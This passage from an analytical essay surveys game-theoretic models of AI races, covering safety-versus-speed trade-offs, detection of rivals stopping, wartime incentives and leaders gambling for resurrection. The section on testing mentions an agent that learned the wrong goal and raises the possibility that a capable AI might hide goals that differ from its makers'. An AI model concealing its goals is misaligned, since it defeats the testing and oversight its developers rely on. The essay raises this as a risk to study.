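The evidence about China's intentions is less clear. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They warned that the United States could provoke the race it feared, and noted that a US congressional commission had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024 to reach AGI first. The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, has however pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than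 $53 billion of investment. This shows that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but not what the Chinese government would do if the United States offered to stop.

Grace (2026) argued in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race without having good reasons to. Grace imagined cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A commenter objected that an enemy's horse would affect the other cities too, because the rival wins if its AI is under control and everyone loses if it is not.

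The objection is correct if the rival is certain to build, and it explains why the principal gains by joining at such high levels of risk in the basic model. It is weaker when the rival's choice is still open. In the stag hunt with a 20% risk, the principal should build only if it thinks the rival is more than 56% likely to build. If the risk is 12%, just above the threshold, a 19% chance is enough. So refraining requires a great deal of trust in the rival when the risk is close to the threshold, and less when the technology is more dangerous.

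These figures treat the rival's choice as fixed. The case for restraint is stronger if the rival would copy a visible decision to hold back, and may be weaker if the race has already started. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) assumes that the rival will accelerate by default and finds that the size of a shared catastrophe then has no effect on when a competitor deploys.

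### What one side's choice does to the other's risk

In the LessWrong post's model, the risk of catastrophe comes only from the winner's system, because the first superintelligence either defeats any later ones or prevents them from appearing. But the losing side might still finish its system, which might also escape control.

Suppose instead that each system has its own independent chance q of causing a catastrophe. If both sides build, the total risk is 1 − (1 − q)², so the second builder adds q(1 − q). With payoffs of 1, −1 and −9, a principal will accept at most (1 − q)/9 of added risk. The second builder therefore gains only if q is below one in nine, or about 11.1%. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma below 10%, but a stag hunt only between 10% and 11.1%. Above 11.1%, each side does best not to build, whatever the other does.

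This is a large change from a model in which joining is worthwhile at 90%. It comes from assuming that a second builder adds a full, separate risk instead of none. The added risk is probably somewhere in between, since rival developers use similar methods and may make the same mistakes. The range of the stag hunt also depends on enmity, and runs from 10% to 25% when L = −3.

Instead of competing, a principal could try to make the rival's system safer. Grace modelled this as a choice of how much effort to put into safety rather than speed. In one case, the opponent puts everything into speed, uncontrolled AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of the principal's safety work carries over to the opponent. The principal's best choice is to put all its effort into safety, even though this leaves it no chance of winning. In this example, the opponent's safe victory is almost as good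 for the principal as its own, so the principal gains more by reducing the danger than by trying to win.

Rivals who hate each other have less reason to share safety research. In the earlier example, the rival alone creates a 10% risk. If the principal could halve that risk by sharing its safety research, its expected payoff from staying out of the race would be 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−9) = −1.4. Joining would then be better only if the total risk stayed below about 15.6%, instead of 20%, so the option to share weakens the incentive to race but does not remove it.

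In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also found conditions under which a state should pause while its rival races. In their model, a state that pauses is slower but can still win, and if it does, it wins safely, so pausing reduces the overall danger. They assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, a figure they take from expert surveys while acknowledging the uncertainty.

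Their formulas give two thresholds for how bad a catastrophe must be for states to hold back. The figures here assume two evenly matched states, a loser that gets nothing, and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that they plot. Mutual restraint is stable if a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If a catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad, a state should pause even when its rival races. Between the two thresholds, each state should pause if it trusts the other to do so.

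States are rarely so evenly matched. Roussel and colleagues describe a case they call subversion, in which the leader can pause and still probably win, while the weaker state races because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. Mutual trust does not prevent this, because the weaker state would race even if it were certain that the leader would pause. The leader would have to offer the weaker state something else, such as a share of the benefits.

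### How bad a catastrophe is and how good winning is

The risk threshold for building alone falls as catastrophe gets worse. It is 10% when a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, 1% at 99 times and 0.1% at 999 times. If human extinction is infinitely bad, as some people believe, no principal should build alone when there is any chance of causing it.

If extinction counts as an infinite loss, though, the principal can't use expected value to rank its choices. Holding back also carries some chance of extinction, since someone else might build the AI later or a pandemic might strike that AI could have prevented. Both choices therefore have an expected value of minus infinity. To compare a small risk with a smaller one, the principal has to put a finite value on catastrophe.

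The effect of a very large but finite loss from catastrophe depends on what the rival does. If the rival builds and the principal would add no risk by joining, the loss is equally likely either way, so its size doesn't affect the principal's choice. But if joining adds any risk at all, a large enough loss makes the principal hold back. For example, when the rival creates a 10% risk and a catastrophe is 999 times as bad as winning is good, the principal will join only if doing so adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the risk.

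Winning can also be worth more than the example assumes. Grace noted that some people hope advanced AI will bring long lives of constant thriving, and that they could die just before it arrives if it is delayed. A leader who values winning at 9 instead of 1, with catastrophe still at −9, has a threshold of 50%.

### Whose payoffs count

The leaders of a state or company may value the outcomes, including winning, differently from the people they act for. In the essay for Time, Grace observed that most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors pursuing fame and fortune may care a lot.

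Suppose a president values winning at 1, an ordinary citizen values it at 0.1, and both value a catastrophe at −9. If the rival country is holding back, the president expects to gain from building the AI when the risk of catastrophe is below 10%, while the citizen expects to gain only when it is below about 1.1%. At a 5% risk, the president expects to gain 0.50 and the citizen expects to lose about 0.36. The gamble is rational for the president but not for the country, even without counting losses abroad.

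This is a traditional agency problem in which the president is the agent and the citizens are the principal. Roussel and colleagues noted that a governing party pursues its own interest in staying in power, and that the American four-year election cycle can favour short-term decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. A president who expects to lose the next election unless the country is visibly ahead has more to gain from building than the example assumes, and therefore has a higher threshold for acceptable risk.

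## How competition between developers changes the risk they take

In most of the games above, a principal chose whether to build a system but could not change how dangerous it was. A developer also decides how long to test a system, how tightly to restrict it and when to stop making it more powerful. Researchers have modelled each of these decisions and disagree about whether more rivals, better information or a worse potential disaster would make developers more careful.

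### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models several teams racing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' systems pose no danger.

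A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The payoffs of 1, −1 and −9 in the earlier examples correspond to an enmity of 0.2 on this scale.

Suppose five teams compete, e is 1, µ is 2, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. The cut also adds a point of risk if the team wins, but it wins only one time in five. The gain and the added risk balance when every team chooses a safety level of 40%, so the risk of disaster is 60%. With two teams, each bears the added risk more often because it wins half the time, so neither gains by going below full safety. In general, the safety level is s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, up to a maximum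 of 1.

The contest motive, the incentive to take a prize from a rival, drives the teams down to 40%. Taking the prize changes who wins but doesn't add to the total. If all five teams cut their safety equally, each still has a one-in-five chance of winning.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers at the time were close to not knowing their own capability, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

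If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams choose lower safety levels. If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, meaning that a team places no value on a rival's success. If the leader chose a safety level of 50%, the runner-up would drop to just under 20% to overtake it. The leader is secure only if its safety level is no higher than 30%, since the runner-up would then have to give up safety entirely just to catch up.

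The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.2 | Five teams, e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 12% | 10% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk whenever there is any. Extra teams usually increase it, but with private information and an enmity of 0.2, the risk falls slightly when the number of teams rises from two to five. This happens because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With an enmity of 1, this increase in teams lowers the risk only if capability matters much more, at a µ of about 7 or above.

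The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues more. The risk is highest when the teams have some information, and with two teams and high enmity it rises further when they can see each other's capabilities. The zeros in the first row also come from the generous assumption that a team can make disaster impossible by giving up enough speed.

### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

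In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) gives the weaker of two competitors a chance by adding a parameter, m, for how decisive a lead is. When m is 6, for example, a competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%, the certainty it has in the original model.

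When capabilities are public, competitors who discover that theirs are close take more risks, and those who discover that theirs are far apart have less reason to take them. The second effect is larger when the race is less decisive. If a weak competitor cannot see its rival's capability, it never learns that it has little chance of winning, so it keeps taking risks.

In the case Emery and colleagues plot, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above roughly 6. The two risks are close even in the original model, whose formulas put both at about 49% with those settings. The draft therefore shows that publishing capabilities can make a race safer, but not by how much in any real race. Emery and colleagues confirmed that complete ignorance is at least as safe as public or private information.

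They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. In their version, overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels. With two teams, no information, µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, the original model has no risk. If the loser's system counts for half of overall safety, and the higher score still always wins, the risk rises to 50%. Caution now does a team little good because, if it wins, half of overall safety depends on its rival, and if it loses, its caution only protects a rival whose success it values at nothing.

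These teams can't stay out of the race and can only choose how carefully to run it, so the result doesn't contradict the build-or-hold-back game, in which a dangerous second system gave a principal a reason to stay out.

### Whether more rivals mean more risk

Mattias Polborn, an economist at Vanderbilt University, has worked on two models with opposite results on how competition changes the risk developers take. In the first, from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), each developer decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that ruins everyone. Whether this happens depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize, and those with more powerful technologies are more likely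 to win.

A developer that is stricter than one of its rivals gains by loosening its restrictions to match, since it becomes more competitive without adding any danger. All developers therefore end up with the same restrictions, and how strict these can be depends only on the developer that values winning most. One stable outcome is always that every developer is as reckless as possible. There may also be safer stable outcomes, in which no developer wants to be the first to loosen its restrictions further.

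Polborn works out the risk in the safest of these outcomes for a case where the danger rises in proportion to looseness. With N developers, it is

1 / [1 + N²(1 + v/N) / ((N − 1)αv)],

where v is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how much a power advantage helps. When α is 3, a developer whose technology is 10% more powerful than its only rival's wins 57% of the time. If winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe costs, the risk is 6.7% with two developers and 4.5% with five.

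The formula can understate the risk because it checks only whether a developer would gain from a small loosening. When α is 30, it gives a risk of 42% for two developers and 32% for five. But at 32%, one of the five would gain by loosening its restrictions by a further 5%, and restraint becomes stable only at a risk of about 38%. Extra rivals still reduce the risk, but by much less than the formula implies. By either calculation, a lone developer would be safest because it has no rivals to beat.

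Polborn's model differs from *Racing to the precipice* in when a developer's recklessness can harm it. In *Racing to the precipice*, a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins. With more rivals, a team wins less often, so its own carelessness is less likely to harm it. In Polborn's model, a reckless developer can destroy itself and everyone else whether or not it would have won. Extra rivals don't reduce that danger, and they make a small advantage less likely to secure the prize.

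*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, and safety makes the AGI less likely to cause doom. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

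They also find a critical number of firms above which the race is so unsafe that a firm expects to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, yet the firms keep racing. In UChicago Harris (2026), an announcement from the University of Chicago's school of public policy, Dziuda explained that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

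Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 1, losing the race is worth 0 and doom is worth −9 to every firm. With two firms the risk of doom is 4%, and the winner expects 0.96 − 0.36 = 0.60. With five firms the risk is 12%, and the winner expects 0.88 − 1.08 = −0.20, so all five would be better off if AGI never arrived. But a firm that loses expects −1.08, so each would still rather win.

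A firm in the five-way race has a one-in-five chance of winning and an expected payoff of about −0.90. Quitting would mean giving up that chance at the prize, but it would still be better if it cut the risk of doom by at least two percentage points. Each firm has reason to stay in the race, despite its negative expected payoff, only if its departure would reduce the risk by less than that.

When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but whether the risk of doom rises or falls depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same cutoff. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety in markets with few firms, because a developer can then increase both speed and safety.

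### Whether a worse disaster deters anyone

In both of Polborn's models, developers care how bad a catastrophe would be because their choices affect how likely it is. Tan reaches a different conclusion by modelling the moment when two players could each deploy a finished system. The first to deploy becomes the leader and the other the follower.

Suppose the system has a 90% chance of working, in which case it is worth 50 to the leader and nothing to the follower. Deploying it costs the leader 9. If it fails, it causes a catastrophe in which each player loses 900. The leader expects 45 − 90 − 9 = −54. The follower doesn't pay to deploy but faces the same risk of catastrophe, so it expects −90. Leading is therefore better than following, even though the leader expects to lose.

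With these numbers, leading is better than following whenever the system is worth more than 10, but deploying is better than having no system at all only when it is worth more than 110. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe were 9,000 instead of 900, the upper limit would rise to 1,010. The lower limit would stay at 10 because the expected loss from catastrophe cancels out of the comparison between leading and following, as it did in the build-or-hold-back game when the rival was sure to build. In this model, a worse catastrophe means that the leader expects to be worse off than with no system in more of the cases where it deploys, but it doesn't make anyone deploy sooner.

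The cancellation depends on a player comparing its own deployment now with a rival's deployment now. A player might also hope that nobody deploys for a while. In Tan's setup, the system is more likely to work if more time is spent on safety research, so waiting can reduce the danger.

Suppose that another year of research would halve the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. If the player waits, its rival may deploy during the year at the 10% risk. If the rival does not, the player deploys after the year and expects a payoff of 47.5 − 45 − 9 = −6.5. Waiting is then better than deploying now if the rival is less than about 57% likely to deploy during the year. If a catastrophe costs 9,000, waiting is better unless the rival is more than 93% likely to deploy. In this version, a worse catastrophe does deter the player, except when the rival is almost certain to deploy.

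Tan acknowledges part of this. If a player could confirm that its rival was far from being able to deploy, it would go back to weighing the full harm of a catastrophe. The danger returns near the end of the race, when a trailing player may rush out an unsafe system because it sees that its rival is about to deploy.

The cancellation also fails when the players differ in how safe they think their systems are. If a catastrophe costs 900, a player that believes its own system is one percentage point safer than its rival's gains 9 by keeping the rival from deploying. Tan calls this gain a saviour premium. It covers the entire cost of deploying, so the player would deploy even a system worth almost nothing. A player that believed its rival's system was one point safer would wait until its own was worth 20. The saviour premium grows with the size of the disaster, so the people most afraid of a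 catastrophe could have the strongest reason to race, provided that they trust themselves more than their rivals. If both sides believe their own system is safer, at least one of them is wrong.

### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

Tan's players make one final decision about a finished system. Developers can also stop making their systems more powerful before that point. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modelled two firms that each choose when to stop. A firm that stops can't restart, but it keeps earning profits from the technology it already has. Its profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits lasts until both have stopped.

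If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain limit in any equilibrium. The limit is the point where the danger from going further would outweigh the extra profit for a firm that expects its rival to stay exactly where it is, which is the most favourable assumption the firm could make about competition. At that point, either firm can stop, knowing that the other will see it and stop too.

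A race that stops at the ceiling can still be very dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, whose rates are only illustrative, a firm that is level with its rival can raise its profits at a rate of 80% a year by advancing alone. The rate of disaster starts at 20% a year and grows by about half each year. The ceiling comes when the two rates are equal, after about three and a half years. In the equilibrium they plot, both firms stop there, but the chance that a disaster has happened by then is 78%. A firm whose rival never got started would stop after about 1.9 years, at a cumulative risk of 44%.

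A delay in finding out that a rival has stopped can remove the limit. Suppose each firm earns $1 billion a year and discounts future profits at 10% a year. If both stop now, each firm's future profits are worth $10 billion. If both continue, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 30% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 5%, and disaster strikes at a rate of 31%. Racing until disaster strikes is worth $6.25 billion to each firm.

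Both firms would prefer to stop, but the first to stop falls behind as its rival's technology improves, and the danger continues until the rival notices. If the rival takes a year on average to notice, stopping first is worth about $7.5 billion, which is more than racing until disaster strikes. If it takes four years, stopping first is worth only $4.9 billion. Neither firm then gains by stopping alone, so racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium. With these numbers, that happens only if the average delay is longer than two years. Other equilibria, in which both firms stop, may exist at the same time.

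When detection takes a year, each firm would still rather be the second to stop. A firm that continues until it learns that its rival has stopped gets about $9.9 billion, compared with $7.5 billion for stopping first. The two firms may therefore hold out against each other, in what economists call a war of attrition. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some further conditions on profits and risk, both firms eventually stop if detection is fast enough. On average, they then overshoot the ceiling by an amount that is at most roughly proportional to the average delay in detection.

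A firm may also worry that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop at once or race forever. When trust is high, they are likely but not certain to stop.

When firms can detect sooner that a rival has stopped, they need more trust to stop now rather than wait for confirmation, but less trust to stop first rather than race forever. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm expects its rival either to stop now or never to stop. With a one-year detection delay, a firm should stop now only if it is about 98% sure that its rival will too. With a four-year delay, 94% is enough, because waiting for confirmation takes longer and is worse for the firm. For a firm considering whether to stop first, a one-year delay makes stopping better than racing forever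 if the firm is more than 76% sure that its rival would follow. With a four-year delay, stopping first is never better than racing forever, even if the firm is certain that its rival would follow.

### Letting a rival take the first risk

Firms may also wait for each other to deploy first, whereas in the war of attrition they wait for each other to stop. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy an AI system in the first of two periods or wait for the second. A firm that deploys early finds out whether its system is safe, and can withdraw it if it isn't. A firm that waits can run tests, which may be unreliable, and can also watch what happens to its rival. It learns more from its rival when their two systems are more alike.

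Suppose the two systems are identical and have a 90% chance of being safe. A firm that deploys in the first period earns $10 million in that period if the system is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm loses $150 million, the part of the damage for which it is legally liable. Deploying in the first period therefore loses $6 million on average. If the systems are safe, the market is worth $20 million in total in the second period. The firms split this equally unless only one of them deployed early, in which case that firm gets more.

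Suppose first that tests are perfectly reliable and that a firm that enters late gets only $3 million of the $20 million. If both firms wait and test, each expects $9 million. A firm that deploys early while its rival waits expects to lose $6 million in the first period and make 90% of $17 million in the second, a total of $9.3 million. Its rival would expect only $2.7 million from entering late, so it does better to deploy early too. Each then expects $3 million instead of $9 million. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, and it happens even though both firms could have learned everything they needed from tests.

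Now suppose that tests reveal nothing and that a latecomer gets $8 million. A firm whose rival deploys early expects $3 million if it also deploys early and $7.2 million if it waits to see the result. Each firm would therefore prefer the other to go first. If neither deploys, nobody finds out whether the technology is safe, and both firms make nothing.

Choi and colleagues compared what two competing firms do with what would maximise their combined profit. For a given first-mover advantage, competition leads firms to deploy too early when the technology is fairly likely to be safe, but leads to too little early deployment when it is riskier. When the risk is higher still, neither firm deploys early, which is also best for their combined profit. "Too little" is judged only by the firms' profit, and people who would bear damage that the firms don't pay for may prefer the delay.

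When competing systems are more similar, each firm can learn more from its rival's experience, which encourages waiting. But it is also more likely that both systems will turn out to be safe, which is when a head start is most valuable. Choi and colleagues find that, overall, greater similarity makes a race to the bottom more likely. They also find that firms may rush partly because they expect their rivals to rush. In such cases, if every firm were waiting, none would gain by rushing alone.

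### Which assumptions drive the disagreements

In all the models, developers take more risk when doing so has more effect on who gets the prize. They therefore take more risk when enmity is greater, when the first-mover advantage is larger, and when a small lead can decide the contest. Most of the models also imply that developers would take less risk if they acted together. The exception is the waiting case in Choi and colleagues, where firms that acted together would deploy sooner.

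The models differ on how the number of rivals affects risk because they make different assumptions about whose mistakes matter. If only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, extra rivals usually make each developer less careful, since it will probably lose and its carelessness won't matter. If the least careful developer can ruin everyone, extra rivals can make each one more careful. Emery and colleagues also let the loser cause harm and found more risk, but they averaged the two competitors' safety levels, which allows one to rely on the other's caution. Polborn's model rules this out because one reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. For AI, the effect of extra rivals may depend on how close the losing systems are to the winner's when the race ends.

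The findings about information don't contradict each other, because they concern different facts. Armstrong and colleagues considered what teams know about each other's capability, and Fudenberg and Koh considered whether firms know that a rival has stopped. A developer could in principle let inspectors confirm that it had stopped training new systems without revealing how good its best one was. That would help with the problem Fudenberg and Koh studied without worsening the one Armstrong and colleagues studied, although inspectors might learn a lot about capability while checking.

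The prospect of a worse disaster gives a developer some reason to be careful only if the developer can change the odds. It can in *Racing to the precipice* and in both of Polborn's models, but not in Tan's basic model, where the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system if the developer does not. A developer that says its restraint would make no difference is therefore making a factual claim about its rivals that may be wrong.

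A firm can learn from a rival's disastrous deployment only if both firms survive it. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice might cost its maker a lot of money, and competitors might learn something useful from the failure. But if the first unsafe system kills everyone or takes control from its makers, nobody can withdraw it and deploy a better one in the second period.

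## What war adds: higher stakes, less time and leaders with little to lose

War changes the decision to delegate in three ways. First, defeat is worse. A company that loses a market can usually look for another, but a country that loses a war may lose its territory or independence, and the victor may jail or kill its leaders. Second, there is less time to test a system before using it. Third, the leader who decides may fall from power unless a gamble succeeds.

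### How much worse defeat is

Suppose a country is losing a war and has a 10% chance of winning if it fights on as before. It has built an AI system that could direct its drones and missiles. The system would raise the chance of winning to 40%, but it might cause a catastrophe that ruins both sides, such as nuclear war. As in the earlier examples, winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −9.

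If losing is worth −1, fighting on as before has an expected payoff of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Using the system with a risk r of catastrophe has an expected payoff of (1 − r)(0.4 − 0.6) − 9r. The two are equal when r is about 6.8%, which is the country's private threshold. The table shows how the threshold rises as defeat gets worse.

| Value of losing | Payoff without the system | Payoff with it, at a 10% risk | Private threshold |
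|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.80 | −1.08 | 6.8% |
| −3 | −2.60 | −2.16 | 15.8% |
| −9 | −8.00 | −5.40 | 75% |

In the last row, defeat is as bad as the catastrophe. The country would accept a 75% risk for a better chance of winning, because it has little left to protect.

All of this assumes that the system would help. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the United States may weaken itself against China by lowering its safety standards to adopt AI faster, since unreliable systems cause military mistakes and give adversaries flaws to exploit. If the system in the example raised the chance of winning from 10% to only 15%, a country that valued losing at −3 would accept a risk of no more than 3%. A government that overestimates how much the system would help may therefore take a gamble that is bad even for itself.

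### Less time to test

Suppose again that losing is worth −3, and that six months of testing an AI system would cut its risk of catastrophe from 10% to 2%. A country that tests first expects about −1.55 if it is still fighting when the tests end, and −3 if it has already lost. A country that uses the system untested now expects −2.16. It should test first unless it is more than 42% likely to lose within the six months. In peacetime that chance is close to zero, so the same government would test the same system before using it.

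Tests are also less informative when the system will have to work in unfamiliar conditions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a US think tank, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right anyway. Nobody could have told from its performance in training that it had learned the wrong goal. CNAS warns that a military system might likewise learn to win engagements without regard for escalation. A more capable system might notice that its goals differ from those its makers intended, and hide the difference.

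An enemy has a strong incentive to create the conditions that testers missed. Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate advanced AI systems into misbehaving. A company's customers may find a flaw by accident, but an opposing army will look for one and may wait to exploit it until doing so would cause the most damage.

In a war or crisis, faster weapons also leave commanders less time for each decision, and Rendall and colleagues fear that this could lead states to delegate even the decision to launch nuclear weapons. They grant that an AI might decide more rationally than a frightened person, but they cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks that an AI programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Leaving the final say to people may offer less protection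 than it seems, because someone with a few minutes to act on a lot of machine-produced data may simply approve whatever the machine recommends.

### Leaders who fall either way

Defeat may be much worse for a country's leaders than for its people. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke 1994) treats this as an agency problem between a people and its leader. Voters know far less about a foreign conflict than their leader does, so they can judge the decision to go to war only by its outcome. They discourage reckless wars by removing leaders who lose, but they will sometimes remove a leader who made the best possible decision and was unlucky.

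The same rule does harm once a war is going badly. Suppose a president can end the war by giving up a province, an outcome voters value at −1. Fighting on has a 20% chance of victory, worth 1, and an 80% chance of a heavier defeat, worth −3. Its expected value is −2.2, so voters who knew the odds would want peace. But they will remove a president who gives up the province, just as they would after the heavier defeat. The president therefore has a 20% chance of staying in office by fighting on and none by making peace. Downs and Rocke call the decision to fight on in such cases "gambling for resurrection".

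*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) found that leaders can gamble even when nobody is hiding anything, so better-informed voters may not be enough to stop them. In the paper's model, a leader needs the support of more than half of a group, such as an electorate or a ruling party. The members know everything the leader knows, but they cannot commit in advance to keeping a leader who does badly.

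Suppose the group has 200 members, and each supports the leader with a probability equal to the share of a disputed territory the country gets. By Goemans and Fey's formula, a leader who settles for 40% of the territory has about an 8% chance of staying in office. If the leader instead chooses a risky strategy that is equally likely to win 20% or 60%, the country still gets 40% on average, but the leader's chance rises to 46%. A leader who could settle for 60% would have a 92% chance, and a gamble of the same size would cut it to 54%. So a leader who is cautious when winning may become reckless when losing, without any change in temperament.

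The losing leader would even prefer an equal chance of getting a 60% share or nothing. That gamble lowers the country's average share to 30% but still gives the leader a 46% chance of survival.

Goemans and Fey applied their model to Germany in the First World War. By the end of 1916, Germany's political leaders badly needed a peace that would satisfy their supporters. They chose unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. Britain understood the danger but would not offer terms that might have ended the war and removed the need to gamble. The United States declared war in April 1917, and Germany lost the following year.

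German leaders knew this risked disaster, but they accepted the risk because the alternative looked like defeat. However, the submarines did what their commanders ordered. The danger came from the enemy's response, and it threatened Germany rather than humanity as a whole.

These models omit one reason for leaders to be cautious about a dangerous AI system. The worst that can happen to Goemans and Fey's leaders is losing office, whereas an AI catastrophe might kill a leader along with everyone else. A president who would retire comfortably after a defeat has a great deal to lose from a nuclear war, but a dictator who expects the victors or a mob at home to kill him may not. If the president values losing at −1 and the dictator at −9, their private thresholds in the earlier example are 6.8% and 75%.

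The greatest danger may come from leaders who cannot survive losing a war. Better information about the AI system would not change their incentives much, because they may already know the odds and still prefer the gamble. A peace settlement they could survive would change those incentives more, although it might mean letting someone guilty of serious crimes go free.

### A leading state and a lagging one

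The example of the losing country did not focus on the enemy's technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing over a risky technology, with one ahead of the other. Each state can choose a safer version or a more capable one, and as it learns more about the technology over time, it can get the same capability at less risk. A disaster harms both states. The paper examines when a state will deploy the technology before learning how to make it safe.

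They find that a lagging state holds back until it catches up if it is far behind or if it and its rival are only moderately hostile. If the two are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk then falls if it catches up.

An example with invented payoffs, much simpler than the model, can illustrate why. Suppose the laggard's AI system has a 10% risk of catastrophe and the leader's system adds no risk. If losing is worth −1 to the laggard, the highest risk it will accept is 6.8%, so it holds back. If losing is worth −3, that threshold rises to 15.8% and it uses the system. Now suppose the laggard is so far behind that the system would raise its chance of winning only from zero to 10%. Its threshold is then about 6% even if losing is worth −3, so it holds back again.

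Next, suppose the laggard catches up and can build a system that gives it an even chance of winning with only a 2% risk of catastrophe. It will use this system whether losing is worth −1 or −3. The shared risk between bitter enemies falls from 10% to 2%, because the laggard no longer has to sacrifice safety to compete. But the laggard in a milder rivalry had not been using the technology at all, so the risk there rises from zero to 2%.

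When bitter enemies are close in capability, helping the one that is behind to learn can therefore reduce the danger. Unfortunately, a state is least willing to share knowledge with such an enemy.

Stafford and colleagues also find that competitors can cancel out an improvement in safety by using the technology more boldly, an effect known as risk compensation. Suppose researchers cut the risk of the laggard's original system from 10% to 5%. A laggard that values losing at −1 had been holding back, but the risk is now below its threshold, so it deploys the system and the shared risk rises from zero to 5%. A laggard that values losing at −3 was already using the system, so the shared risk falls from 10% to 5%. Stafford and colleagues likewise find that risk compensation weakens or reverses the gain when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies.

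The reversal also depends on the size of the improvement. If researchers cut the risk to 0.1%, the milder rival would still start using the system, but the danger would be very small.

Modeling Cooperation, a research group that built an interactive version of a related model, describes how this could happen among companies. In its scenario, researchers discover a cheap way to make AI systems safer and tell every relevant company and government, but a few years later the systems in use are as risky as before. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests a possible real case. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it more reliable, which may have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous models. This is a plausible guess, since nobody can observe what the developers would have released otherwise.

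### What leaders knew about nuclear risks

People often cite the first atomic test as a case in which a government gambled with the whole world. The United States carried out the test, Trinity, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that an atomic explosion might make the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction could spread through the entire atmosphere.

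Hans Bethe, who went on to lead the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, calculated that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They compared the energy that fusion could release in hot air with the energy the air would lose by radiation. They found that, even under assumptions that favoured ignition, the loss was always greater, so any reaction would die out. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data.

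The best-known odds come from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe later rejected this account and said there had never been any possibility of igniting the atmosphere.

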